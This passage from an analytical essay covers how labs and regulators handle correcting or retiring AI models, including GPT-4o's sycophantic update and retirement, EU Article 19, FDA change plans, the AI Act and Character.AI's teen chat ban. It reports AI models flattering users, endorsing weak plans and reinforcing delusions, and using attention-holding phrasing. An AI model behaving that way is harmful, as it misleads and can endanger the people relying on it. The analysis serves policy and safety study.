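Delaying a correction can also make it more harmful, because new users become attached in the meantime. The sycophantic update had been available to all users for only about three days before the rollback began, so few people can have come to depend on it. GPT-4o itself was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, and most of the people who grew attached to it in that time had never chosen it over another model. A provider that discovers a flaw early therefore has a strong reason to correct it before users come to depend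 on it.

The argument about new users was much weaker by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good, because only paying users who selected the model could still use it. OpenAI could have stopped new users from selecting it, as Microsoft does with aging models on Azure, while letting existing users keep it longer. But that would not have protected the existing users, who may have been most at risk.

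### When the flaw shapes the preference

Advocates of quick correction can argue that users' wish to keep a flattering model deserves less weight because the flattery helped to produce that wish. The A/B test supports part of this argument, since users preferred the more sycophantic version before they had any long history with it. The retirement of GPT-4o is less clear. Wu found that the model's defenders also praised its writing and complained that nothing else could do the same work, and flattery doesn't explain why someone prefers one model's fiction to another's.

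The argument could also be used to dismiss any preference, because every preference has a cause. People come to like their friends, for example, partly because their friends are kind to them. If a provider dismisses all praise for a model as a symptom of manipulation, nothing users say can count against a correction. The provider needs evidence of a flaw that doesn't depend on whether users like the behavior, such as tests in which the model endorses a dangerous plan or agrees with a false belief.

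Users' own reflection can help show how much weight their preference for the old behavior deserves. A provider could show people examples in which the model praised good and bad work equally, explain how training had rewarded this, and ask whether they still wanted the old behavior. Some would probably feel deceived. Others might say they know the praise is exaggerated and enjoy it anyway, which would make their preference much harder to dismiss. None of the studies of GPT-4o's users tried this.

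### Choice, benefit and sudden loss

Adults are free to choose entertainment, friends and habits that aren't good for them, and many users see no reason why a company should forbid them a flattering chatbot. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it also promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" and described plans for a version of ChatGPT based on treating adults like adults. ChatGPT's settings for warmth and enthusiasm give people a choice about style, provided that making the model warmer doesn't also make it more likely to agree with them when they are wrong.

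The argument from autonomy is strongest when an adult knows about the flaw and is the only person it affects. Users of the April 2025 update didn't know about the flaw, because OpenAI hadn't announced the change and didn't itself know how sycophantic the model was. Someone with delusions may be unable to recognize that a chatbot is reinforcing them. Several of the lawsuits concern minors, and the federal case concerns the death of a ChatGPT user's mother. Autonomy is therefore a good reason for a provider to let users choose a tone, but a much weaker reason to keep a model that confirms dangerous beliefs.

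A second argument for restraint is that a patient, encouraging chatbot may help people with few alternatives the most, such as those whose disability or isolation limits their contact with others. Research on GPT-4o has recorded users describing such benefits but hasn't measured how they fared with and without the model. The risks may also be greatest for some of the same people. In July 2026 a disabled man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). In the empathy study, GPT-4o became much worse at recognizing a crisis during the conversation with the lonely retiree.

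One lawsuit and one script aren't enough to establish whether GPT-4o did vulnerable users more harm than good, but they do show that a provider has to consider these users on both sides of the argument. Many of the benefits, such as being available at night or explaining something for the tenth time without irritation, don't depend on flattery, so a corrected model could keep them. But even a careful correction could take something away from users who rely on a particular model's way of talking.

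The harm of a sudden loss is easier to document. After Replika removed erotic roleplay, for example, many users expressed distress in their online communities. Such distress is a strong reason to warn people, preserve their conversations and offer help, but it isn't by itself a reason to keep a flaw. If it were, the more attached people became to a harmful behavior, the less a provider could do about it.

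Providers can avoid some of the hurt without reducing safety. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November 2025 an OpenAI employee posted that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Wu describes how such statements became part of the dispute over how the company treated its users. They did not protect anyone from the model's faults, and they gave attached users another reason to distrust OpenAI's explanations.

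### Safety fixes and commercial choices

Users who accept that safety can justify a correction may still suspect that a company is using safety as an excuse to cut costs. They can check for three things that a genuine safety fix should include: a description of the fault, measurements from before and after the change, and a correction everywhere people could encounter the fault.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o doesn't fit this description well, but the company didn't present it as a safety fix. It cited better successors and low use, and left the model available through the API. If OpenAI had considered the model too dangerous for its own app, where it controls the safeguards, it would have had to explain why other companies could still build chatbots with it.

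Safety may still have played a part. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. A company facing lawsuits over a model also has a reason not to call it dangerous in a retirement notice. Outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI gave to each consideration, so users who wanted to contest the decision couldn't know whether to argue about the model's risks or its running costs.

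The commercial incentive can also discourage a correction. The sycophantic update brought users back more often, so withdrawing it meant giving up a gain in a metric the company cared about. A provider that follows its commercial interest might therefore delay fixing a flaw that users enjoy but quickly retire an old model that few of them use.

The router comes closer to a genuine safety fix, because OpenAI described the danger and limited the remedy to conversations where it expected that danger. OpenAI could help others judge whether the balance is right by publishing how many messages the router sends to a different model, how many of those came from people in distress, and how often the replacement model gave a better answer than the user's chosen model would have.

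## What the law requires when a digital service changes

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) sets fairly specific rules for changes to a digital service that a consumer receives over time, such as a subscription. Lawmakers adopted the directive more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and member states have had to apply it since January 1, 2022. The directive fully harmonizes the rules on such changes, so no member state can give its consumers more or less protection on this point.

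### How Article 19 works

Article 19 sets no conditions for changes that keep a service "in conformity", meaning that it still does what the contract promises and what consumers can reasonably expect. A security fix is a typical example. Any other change, however small, must meet three conditions: the contract must allow it and give a valid reason for it, the consumer must not have to pay extra, and the trader must inform the consumer clearly.

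If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for the consumer to access or use, the trader must also tell the consumer reasonably in advance what will change and when. The notice must be on a "durable medium", such as an email the consumer can keep, and must mention the consumer's right to end the contract. The consumer can do so free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later.

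The one exception is that the consumer has no right under Article 19 to end the contract if the trader lets them keep the service without the change, at no extra cost, and that version stays in conformity.

### A subscriber whose model disappears

Suppose a woman in Lisbon pays for ChatGPT mainly to use GPT-4o and learns on January 29, 2026, that OpenAI will withdraw the model on February 13. Applying Article 19 to her case requires interpretation at almost every step, and courts could reach different conclusions.

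OpenAI would probably be modifying a service rather than ending it, since ChatGPT continues with other models. It is harder to say whether her loss is more than minor. She can no longer use the feature she pays for, but OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT still answers everything she asks, with models it considers better. Recital 75 of the directive calls for an objective assessment based on the purpose of the service and the features normal for services of its type. This test favors someone whose work depended on a function that the new models lack. It helps someone who misses a personality less, unless a court accepts that choosing among models with different characters has become a normal feature of chatbots.

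Article 19 doesn't specify how long "reasonably in advance" is. Two weeks is ample for canceling a subscription but short for finding a substitute, so whether it is enough depends on what a court thinks the notice is for. The form of the notice could also be a problem. Campaigners claim that OpenAI posted it on its website without writing to users directly, and a web page that the company can alter later is probably not a durable medium. The short notice wouldn't take away her right to leave, because the 30 days run from the later date and end on March 15.

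OpenAI would struggle to rely on the exception because GPT-4o, though still available through the API, cost extra there and lacked ChatGPT's features. The exception better fits what happened in August 2025, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days.

If she won all these arguments, she could leave and get a refund for the remaining period she had paid for. That helps a customer with an annual plan, but a monthly subscriber could have canceled anyway. Article 19 doesn't oblige a trader to keep offering the old version. The exception gives traders a reason to do so, but a weak one if they would otherwise have to refund only a few subscriptions.

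### Corrections and silent updates

Article 19 may restrict a value correction less than a retirement. If a chatbot endorses users' delusions, its provider can argue that the chatbot falls short of what consumers may reasonably expect, so removing the fault restores conformity. The conditions of Article 19 would then not apply, and the provider could make the change at once. This argument is strong for reversing the sycophantic update of April 2025 and much weaker for a change of tone that is a matter of taste. A provider that makes this argument also admits that the earlier service was defective.

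Silent updates are harder to defend because the duty to inform consumers covers even small changes. A provider can't justify silence by saying it expected a change to be subtle, which was OpenAI's reason for not announcing the April update. A provider might argue that continual retraining is part of the service and doesn't modify it. A court could accept this because Article 19 doesn't define "modify", but the duty to inform would then mean little for AI services.

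### Terms of service and business customers

Terms of service for online products commonly reserve a right to change or drop features. Article 19 also requires the contract to give a valid reason for the change. Recital 75 mentions adapting to a new technical environment or a growing number of users, as well as other important operational reasons. The cost of running many old models might qualify as an operational reason. A clause that allowed changes at any time and for any reason probably wouldn't meet the requirement.

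The bookkeeper can't rely on the directive, because it covers only contracts between traders and consumers, and she uses the model for her business. She has only her contract and the notice periods in the provider's documentation. That documentation also reserves rights for the provider, such as OpenAI's right to shorten notice for safety or compliance. Whether she could enforce a published notice period may depend on whether her contract makes it binding. The same uncertainty affects API customers who expected six months' notice for GPT-4o and got three. A large company may be able to negotiate a written promise that a version will stay available for a fixed time, with compensation if it doesn't, but a customer with one small program usually has to accept the standard terms.

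### What GPT-4o's defenders have asked of the authorities

In the cases of Replika and GPT-4o, officials have mostly pushed for change. Italy's data protection authority issued the order that led Replika to remove erotic roleplay, and the state attorneys general who sued OpenAI object to how its models behaved, not to their withdrawal. Campaigners for GPT-4o have tried to get the authorities to look into its withdrawal.

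In a May 2026 case file, the #Keep4o Community (2026) describes a survey of 645 users. Two researchers prepared the findings for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. Of the respondents with disabilities, 65% called GPT-4o a significant or essential accessibility aid, and all those who had tried GPT-5.2 reported that it did not meet their accessibility needs. The community argues that removing GPT-4o and rerouting its users have a disparate impact under the Americans with Disabilities Act, meaning that they harm disabled people more than others, even if OpenAI didn't intend this.

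The campaign's own community led the survey, so the results can show that some disabled users relied on the model but not how common this was. In the survey's main statistical comparison, 55.1% of the users who benefited most from GPT-4o as an accessibility aid lost support through rerouting, against 35.2% of the comparison group. This doesn't fit the legal argument well, because a claim of disparate impact would need a comparison between disabled and non-disabled users. Even with that comparison, a court would have to decide whether the act can require a company to keep offering a general product because it helps disabled customers.

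The case file mentions neither a formal complaint to the two states nor a reply from them. Its concrete request is that OpenAI restore GPT-4o for paying users or sell access to it as a "legacy tier" with daily limits. Such a tier would give users the continuity that Article 19 doesn't provide. But because it would cost extra, it wouldn't meet the directive's exception, so European subscribers who have a right to leave would keep that right.

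In a press release from February 10, 2026, the #keep4o Community (2026) also called on the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate Banking Committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving consumers and deliberately degrading older models. The group says that Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o", and that users renewed subscriptions because of his assurances. That remark alone is weak evidence of deception, since a company can have no plans in October and make some by January. The group also says Altman promised "plenty of notice", which is harder to reconcile with the 15 days users got.

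### Medical devices: approving changes before they happen

Updates pose a different problem for medical device regulators, who check a device before it goes on sale, because the manufacturer may want to keep improving the AI inside it. Reviewing every update would make patients wait longer for corrections, but without any further review, the device in use would soon differ from the one regulators checked.

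The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The agency announced its final guidance on these plans in the Federal Register (2024) and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Under this guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

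Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the software on images from new scanners. It could require each new version to find at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images, and no fewer than the old version on any type of scanner already in use. The assessment of effects would cover, for example, whether retraining could make the software worse on old scanners. The company could not release a version under the plan if it failed the test. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that changes must stay within the device's intended use, so the plan also could not cover a version that looked for pneumonia as well.

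A manufacturer can't use a plan to cover whatever updates it later decides to make. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA wants a limited number of specific modifications. Such a plan would suit a provider that already knows which fault it will correct and how to test the correction. The provider of a general chatbot would find a plan much harder to write, because it can't list in advance everything that users do with the chatbot or every habit that retraining might alter.

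### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a similar approach for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of certain medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. For most of the uses the act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

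A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, defines this as a change that is made after the system is on the market and was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented don't count. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so it is less clear how far this exception helps a provider that retrains a model by hand and releases a new version. That provider could still argue that its first assessment had planned for the update.

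*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a provider that replaces the language model inside its tool for ranking job applicants. If the new model makes the tool's predictions noticeably more or less accurate, the provider may need a new assessment, depending on which changes were anticipated in the first one. Providers therefore have a reason to define the first assessment broadly. CERRE suggests that the European Commission publish examples of changes that do and don't count. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines.

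It is also unclear whether an improvement can be a substantial modification. The definition covers changes that "affect" compliance and doesn't specify for better or worse, so correcting a bias against some applicants might require a new assessment. But the concept comes from EU product safety law, where the test in official guidance is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Under that test, a correction that only reduces risk would not be a substantial modification. A provider would still need evidence that the correction had no harmful side effects, which is hard to get for the same reasons that negative flips are hard to predict.

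The act's high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. The omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The requirements will apply to the uses listed in the act, including recruitment and credit scoring, starting December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, starting August 2, 2028.

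### Safety without continuity

The FDA's plans and the AI Act protect patients, job applicants and others whom a faulty change could hurt. Neither gives users a right to keep a version they prefer, and a change can satisfy the rules while breaking something that depended on the old behavior. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for complications afterward, with alarm thresholds based on those ratings. An update covered by a plan makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may become less reliable because their thresholds were set for the old ratings.

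These rules don't cover most of the users in the earlier examples. A general chatbot or a program that reads invoices isn't normally a high-risk system, and CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment to compare a change with. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date and to inform companies that build on the models about the models' capabilities and limits, but it doesn't require them to keep an old version running. Consumer law applies alongside the act, so the subscriber in Lisbon could still rely on Article 19.

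The AI Act's transition rules could discourage companies from correcting flaws in older systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A company with an older recruitment tool would therefore lose its exemption if it significantly changed the design to correct a flaw.

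## How a lab could stage a correction of a model's values

Outside medical devices and other high-risk uses, the law leaves a lab largely free to decide how it corrects a model's values. Suppose a lab finds that its chat model praises weak business plans and wants it to assess them honestly. It could replace the model overnight, or it could spread the correction over nine steps. OpenAI and Anthropic already take many of these steps, though not always for the same release:

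| Step | Status at OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|
| State the intended behavior publicly | Both do this |
| Find out who relies on the old behavior | Partly done; researchers advise a fuller check |
| Run regression tests | Done for many skills and risks; OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy in 2025 |
| Test with volunteers | OpenAI has promised this for some updates |
| Release to a small share of users | OpenAI does this |
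| Keep the old version available in parallel | Both do this for some models and customers |
| Give notice and help with migration | Both do this, but the amount varies |
| Monitor the results | Both do this, with gaps |
| Keep a rollback ready | Both have reversed faulty changes |

### Preparing the correction

A public description of the intended behavior gives users something to compare the model with and helps the lab tell a successful correction from a side effect. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. According to its release notes, OpenAI extended the spec's guidance on self-harm in October 2025 to cover delusions and mania. The model should acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing false or harmful ideas. A new section, "Respect real-world ties", discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. In December OpenAI added principles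 for users aged 13 to 17. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it includes firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Explanations can guide a model in situations that no rule covers, but they are harder to test because two people may disagree about what they require.

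Publishing a value doesn't ensure that the model acts on it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025. A lab can also change a model before it publishes the guidance describing the change. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-5 that it had trained to respond better to people in distress. It announced the new guidance on delusions and mania 24 days later.

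The lab also has to find out who relies on the old behavior. Do and colleagues propose four questions that a company can answer before it changes a chatbot. Does the change remove something people's relationship with the chatbot depends on? Does it affect especially vulnerable people? Will users learn about it in time? Will they get practical help?

These questions work better for removals than for value corrections. The question about relationships concerns features, so Do and colleagues rated the sycophantic GPT-4o update as low-risk on that point, because users still had the same model with the same functions. They gave the same rating to an update at Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, even though users complained that characters no longer matched their old personalities. A corrected model would usually keep all its features too. But De Freitas and colleagues found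 that people expected to mourn a companion whose personality had changed, so the lab should also ask whether users would still recognize the model.

The lab could ask a sample of users what they would miss, and ask API customers for examples of answers they need to keep, because usage figures can't show which behaviors people depend on.

The regression tests should include cases where the model's answers should change and others where they shouldn't. The model should stop praising weak plans but still praise good ones and write kind condolence letters. If the lab tested only weak plans, a model that criticized everything would pass. Training methods that keep a new model close to the old one can reduce unwanted changes, but they may also preserve the flaw.

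Chishti and colleagues point out that developers have no established way to tell whether a set of test prompts covers the behavior that matters. Developers also lack a principled way to decide how many failures to tolerate. If a lab rejects any model that loses one right answer in 1,000, chance variation will block many good corrections. If it tolerates 50 such losses, it may approve a model that fails a whole group of users.

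### Releasing it in stages

Volunteer testers can notice problems that the lab didn't think to test for, and OpenAI has promised to involve them before some releases. But they probably enjoy change more than most users do. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to sign up, and people who love the old model may stay away or join only to vote against its replacement. The lab could reduce this bias by inviting a random sample of the old model's regular users.

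Next, the lab can release the model to a small share of users, as OpenAI does in its A/B tests. The April 2025 update showed that users' approval can mislead a lab, and a small test can also miss rare harms. If the new model mishandles one conversation in 10,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no such case. With 30,000 conversations, the chance falls to 5%.

A gradual release can also provide evidence the studies of GPT-4o's users could not. If the lab randomly selects who gets the corrected model first, it can ask both groups how they are doing and compare their answers over several months. The lab has to keep each person on the same version throughout, or the model's character will seem to change from day to day.

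If the lab keeps the old version available alongside the new one, customers can compare the two before they switch. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains how administrators of business and university accounts can turn on older models for a limited transition period. This arrangement can confuse customers. The article lists GPT-4o as available, although a notice at the top says that OpenAI retired it in February 2026. A more serious drawback is that the old version still has the flaw, so the lab needs to set a date for withdrawing it.

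On May 28, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. It had given 15 days for GPT-4o. Many companies do worse. Of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues compiled, 20 came without adequate notice and 22 without practical help. A lab correcting a model's values could help users by showing them old and new answers to the same questions. A teacher who uses the model to encourage beginners could then see what has changed and ask the model to start with the strengths of a beginner's plan.

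Advance notice is useful only if people act on it, but many of the developers in Kim's data moved after the shutdown date. Advance notice can also be dangerous. If a lab announces that its model will stop helping people break into computers next month, attackers will hurry to use it before then. The lab should correct such a flaw first and explain the change afterward.

After the release, monitoring works best for problems the lab already tracks. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of answers. Within a week, its automated tools detected an increase in content flags, and it rolled the version back. But when OpenAI unintentionally lowered the thinking time for GPT-5.2's "Extended" setting on January 10, 2026, it didn't restore the old level until February 4.

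Complaints are a poor measure of whether a correction succeeded. People who miss the old model's praise will write to the lab, while someone who avoided a bad investment may never know that the old model would have recommended it. The lab therefore has to keep testing how the model judges weak plans.

A rollback is harder to use after a value correction than after an ordinary update, because it brings back the flaw. The lab could prepare a safer fallback, such as the old model with an added instruction to look for weaknesses in every plan. It should also decide before the release which test results would trigger a rollback, much as manufacturers set tests in advance in the FDA's change control plans. If it waits until users protest to decide, it may mistake an unpopular correction for a failed one.

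### Separating style from values

Some people who would accept honest criticism still want to hear it kindly. A lab can spare them part of the disruption if it corrects the model's judgment but keeps its tone. ChatGPT lets users choose a base style, such as "Friendly", and adjust its warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji. OpenAI cited these controls when it retired GPT-4o. Labs can also change style without retraining, as OpenAI did in January 2026 when it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt.

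The Model Spec offers one way to keep the two apart. Since September 2025 it has ranked instructions in five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nothing in a conversation can override a root rule, but a user's wishes can override a guideline. The lab could therefore make "don't endorse a plan that seems unsound" a root rule and "sound encouraging" a guideline. Users could then get the same judgment in different tones. One who wanted blunt answers might read, "This bakery won't cover its rent," while another might read, "You've clearly put a lot of work into this, but I don't think the bakery would cover its rent."

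To check that the warmth setting changes only the model's tone, the lab can submit the same 100 bad plans at every level of warmth. If the model endorsed 5 of them at the neutral setting and 15 at the warmest, for example, the setting would also be changing the model's judgment. OpenAI's release notes and its announcement of GPT-4o's retirement describe ChatGPT's controls but don't report such a test.

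A model's tone and judgment probably overlap to some extent. Like any other training, training a model to be warmer can have side effects on its judgment. Tone also conveys judgment, so a cheerful reply to someone who plans to stop taking essential medication may sound like approval even if it never recommends the plan. Even OpenAI's expert testers had trouble distinguishing the two before the April 2025 update.

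In March 2026 OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…", and presented this as an improvement in tone. But teasers also encourage users to send another message, in a way they may not notice, so removing them affects how strongly the model's replies hold users' attention.

A lab can't correct a model's judgment and leave its manner unchanged when the warmth itself causes the harm. If an isolated person is withdrawing from friends because a chatbot is so affectionate, the lab has to remove some of the affection. It can keep the patience and humor, but it should admit that it is taking something away. Telling users that only the model's judgment has changed would be false, and people who know the model well would notice.

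### Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat

In late 2025 Character.AI withdrew open-ended chats with its characters from users under 18 in stages. On October 29 it announced that these chats would end by November 25. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, then progressively less, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Minors made up about 10% of its 20 million users, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

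The company was facing several lawsuits, at least one connected to a teenager's suicide. It said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teens "even when content controls work perfectly". It therefore treated open-ended chat itself as the problem and withdrew it instead of correcting what the characters said.

When Character.AI banned minors from chatting with its AI characters, it took several of the steps that researchers advise. It announced the change in its app, on its blog and in user forums, consulted experts on teen safety, and gave teens lists of other forums and mental health resources, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Teens could still read their old chats, according to techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, a repost of an article from The Verge. The company also offered a substitute called Stories, in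 which teens choose characters and a genre, then make choices as the plot unfolds. Particle.news' *Character.AI Finalizes Teen Chat Ban, Launches Guided ‘Stories’ Experience* reports that some of the heaviest users got brief grace periods.

Critics who supported the ban worried about its speed. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not addressed the psychological impact of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some young users might feel as if their best friend had died. She asked California's health department to alert parents to the risk of self-harm in the weeks after the cutoff. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, thought the time limits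 were better than an abrupt end but wanted a slower reduction and more help from clinicians.

A fixed daily limit is most abrupt for a service's heaviest users. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, mentions reports of teens who spent up to seven hours a day on it. The two-hour limit took five hours from a seven-hour user on the first day, while someone who chatted for an hour a day noticed nothing at first. The company could instead have reduced each person's own average by a quarter every week. Seven hours would have become about five in the first week, four in the second, three in the third and two in the fourth.

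Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes Reddit posts by grieving and frustrated teens, including one who "cried over it for days". Do and colleagues cite research that found losing access was highly distressing for some users. Their own analysis found no reliable sign that changes affecting vulnerable groups caused stronger reactions, but it included too few such changes to rule this out.

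Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbots that seemed to come from teenagers. Some posters supported limits on minors' use but described an abrupt, total restriction as harmful and asked for alternatives and time to adjust. A language model selected the posts from clues such as mentions of school or parents, and the researchers didn't verify anyone's age. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model was right about 95% of those it labeled teen-relevant, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant ones.

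None of these accounts followed the same teens from before the ban until months afterward. They show that some teens were distressed, but not how long the distress lasted or how many teens slept better, saw more of their friends or avoided a dangerous conversation. Character.AI could have learned more by reducing chat time faster for some randomly chosen teens than for others, offering help to both groups, and asking them how they were doing.

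Some teens may never have stopped using Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that users could easily sign up with a false age and cites anecdotes of young people who still got access, although part of its description seems to predate the ban. Character.AI introduced software that estimates age partly from the characters a person chats with. Its chief executive said that earlier restrictions had driven some minors to less safe services, according to techyes.

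Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 shows how much an age limit depends on enforcement. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that after three months, the share of teens with an account had fallen only from 52% to 42%. About half of those still using the apps said the platforms had never checked their age. The comparison with Character.AI is imperfect because it restricted one service and Australia restricted many. But both restrictions cut off teens who give their true age and may miss those who lie.

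Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cites legal, regulatory and operational difficulties but doesn't mention the ban. It planned to close the platform if no buyer made a workable offer. A closure would also end teens' access to any old chats they hadn't saved with the company's export tool.

### How long to wait

Character.AI gave its young users 27 days' notice. Whether that was too short depends on how much harm the chats were doing and how much a longer notice period would have helped. A lab could weigh the two with a simple formula, illustrated here with invented numbers.

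Suppose the flaw causes h units of harm per day, and the correction would cause D units of harm if it came without warning. The harm from the correction shrinks as the notice period gets longer, but each extra day helps less than the one before. After n days' notice:

total harm = h × n + D × e^(−n/T)

The number T describes how slowly people adapt. After T days' notice, the harm from the disruption has fallen to 37% of D. With D = 900 and T = 90, a mild flaw (h = 2) and a serious one (h = 10) give these totals:

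| Days of notice | Harm from disruption | Total if h = 2 | Total if h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 60 | 462 | 582 | 1,062 |
| 145 | 180 | 470 | 1,630 |
| 365 | 16 | 746 | 3,666 |

Waiting one more day costs h and saves about (D/T) × e^(−n/T). The lab should wait as long as the saving is larger than the cost. The two are equal at:

n = T × ln(D ÷ (h × T))

For the mild flaw, this is 90 × ln(5), or about 145 days. If h × T is at least as large as D, even the first day of waiting does more harm than it prevents, so the lab should act at once. This is the case for the serious flaw, where h × T is 10 × 90 = 900.

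A temporary measure can lengthen the best notice period. If adding an instruction to the system prompt lets the lab reduce the serious flaw's harm from 10 units a day to 2, the best notice period rises from zero to 145 days, and the total harm falls from 900 units to 470.

Longer notice isn't always better for people who adapt slowly. If T is 450 instead of 90, the formula gives a notice period of zero even for the mild flaw, because each day of notice helps users too little to justify the harm of leaving the flaw in place. A lab whose users ignore its announcements would do better to offer them practical help than to postpone the correction.

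The formula also assumes that the correction works. If there is a 50% chance that the flaw stays, acting sooner prevents only half as much harm on average, so the lab should use 5 instead of 10 for the serious flaw. That gives a notice period of about 62 days, which the lab could use to improve the correction.

A more basic problem is that some harms can't be measured on the same scale. No number of corrupted ledgers is equivalent to a death, and a lab that assigns points to both has made a moral judgment before it starts calculating. If a flaw might be contributing to deaths, inconvenience to many people doesn't justify keeping it.

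The formula also measures only total harm, not how it is distributed. A long notice period may spare thousands of people a small disruption while a few vulnerable users bear nearly all the harm from the flaw. The formula doesn't account for people who start relying on the flaw during the notice period, either. Finally, nobody knows h, D or T precisely. In this example, changing h from 2 to 10 moves the best date by almost five months, so a lab should try a range of values before trusting the result.

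### Who may keep the old behavior

A lab doesn't have to treat all users alike. It can offer an opt-out, which lets anyone return to the old behavior. It can exempt existing users, as Replika did for people who had signed up before February 2023, or restrict the old version to people and organizations it approves. Which of these is defensible depends on the flaw:

| Flaw | Opt-out | Exemption for existing users | Restricted access |
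|---|---|---|---|
| Superfluous phrases or odd habits | Yes | Yes | Unnecessary |
| Flattery that can mislead people | Only with a clear label | For a limited time | For tasks where praise plays no part |
| Encouraging delusions or self-harm | No | No | For research only |
| Bias against job applicants | No | No | For audits only |
| Helping people attack others | No | No | For vetted researchers only |

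An opt-out suits flaws that users can recognize and that affect only them. The bookkeeper could have kept the superfluous sentence until she had fixed her program, without harming anyone else. Flattery is a harder case because it misleads people who take it for an honest opinion. Someone who turns on a setting labeled "encouragement only" knows that the praise is weak evidence that their business plan is good. The setting would still be unsuitable for a person who can no longer tell encouragement from fact.

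When a user opts out of a correction, the old behavior may harm someone else. If a model ranks job applicants unfairly, an employer might prefer the old rankings because they match its earlier decisions, but the applicants have no say. The lab should correct the model for every employer and help them adjust.

An exemption for existing users protects the people who would lose most and keeps their number from growing. It makes sense, preferably with an end date, when the flaw is mild and people have built their work or routines around it. It is much harder to justify when the flaw created the attachment. The heavy users who got extra time at Character.AI probably had the most to lose from a sudden end to the chats, but may have been at the greatest risk from them. A short extension with support can be reasonable for these users, but a permanent exemption would leave them with the problem the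 lab set out to correct.

A lab that restricts access to the old version can consider what each customer will use it for. For example, a model that flatters people could safely keep reading invoices, as long as nobody asks it for advice. OpenAI leaves the decision about older models in business and university accounts to the customer's administrator, who may know how colleagues use them but may not know about a particular flaw. A lab that restricts a model for safety reasons should therefore describe the flaw to whoever grants access, and check from time to time that the model is still used only for the approved task.

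For the most dangerous flaws, even approved customers shouldn't keep access to the old version. Researchers may still need it to find out how the flaw arose and whether the correction removed it or only hid it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models, which makes this research possible without keeping the models in public use.
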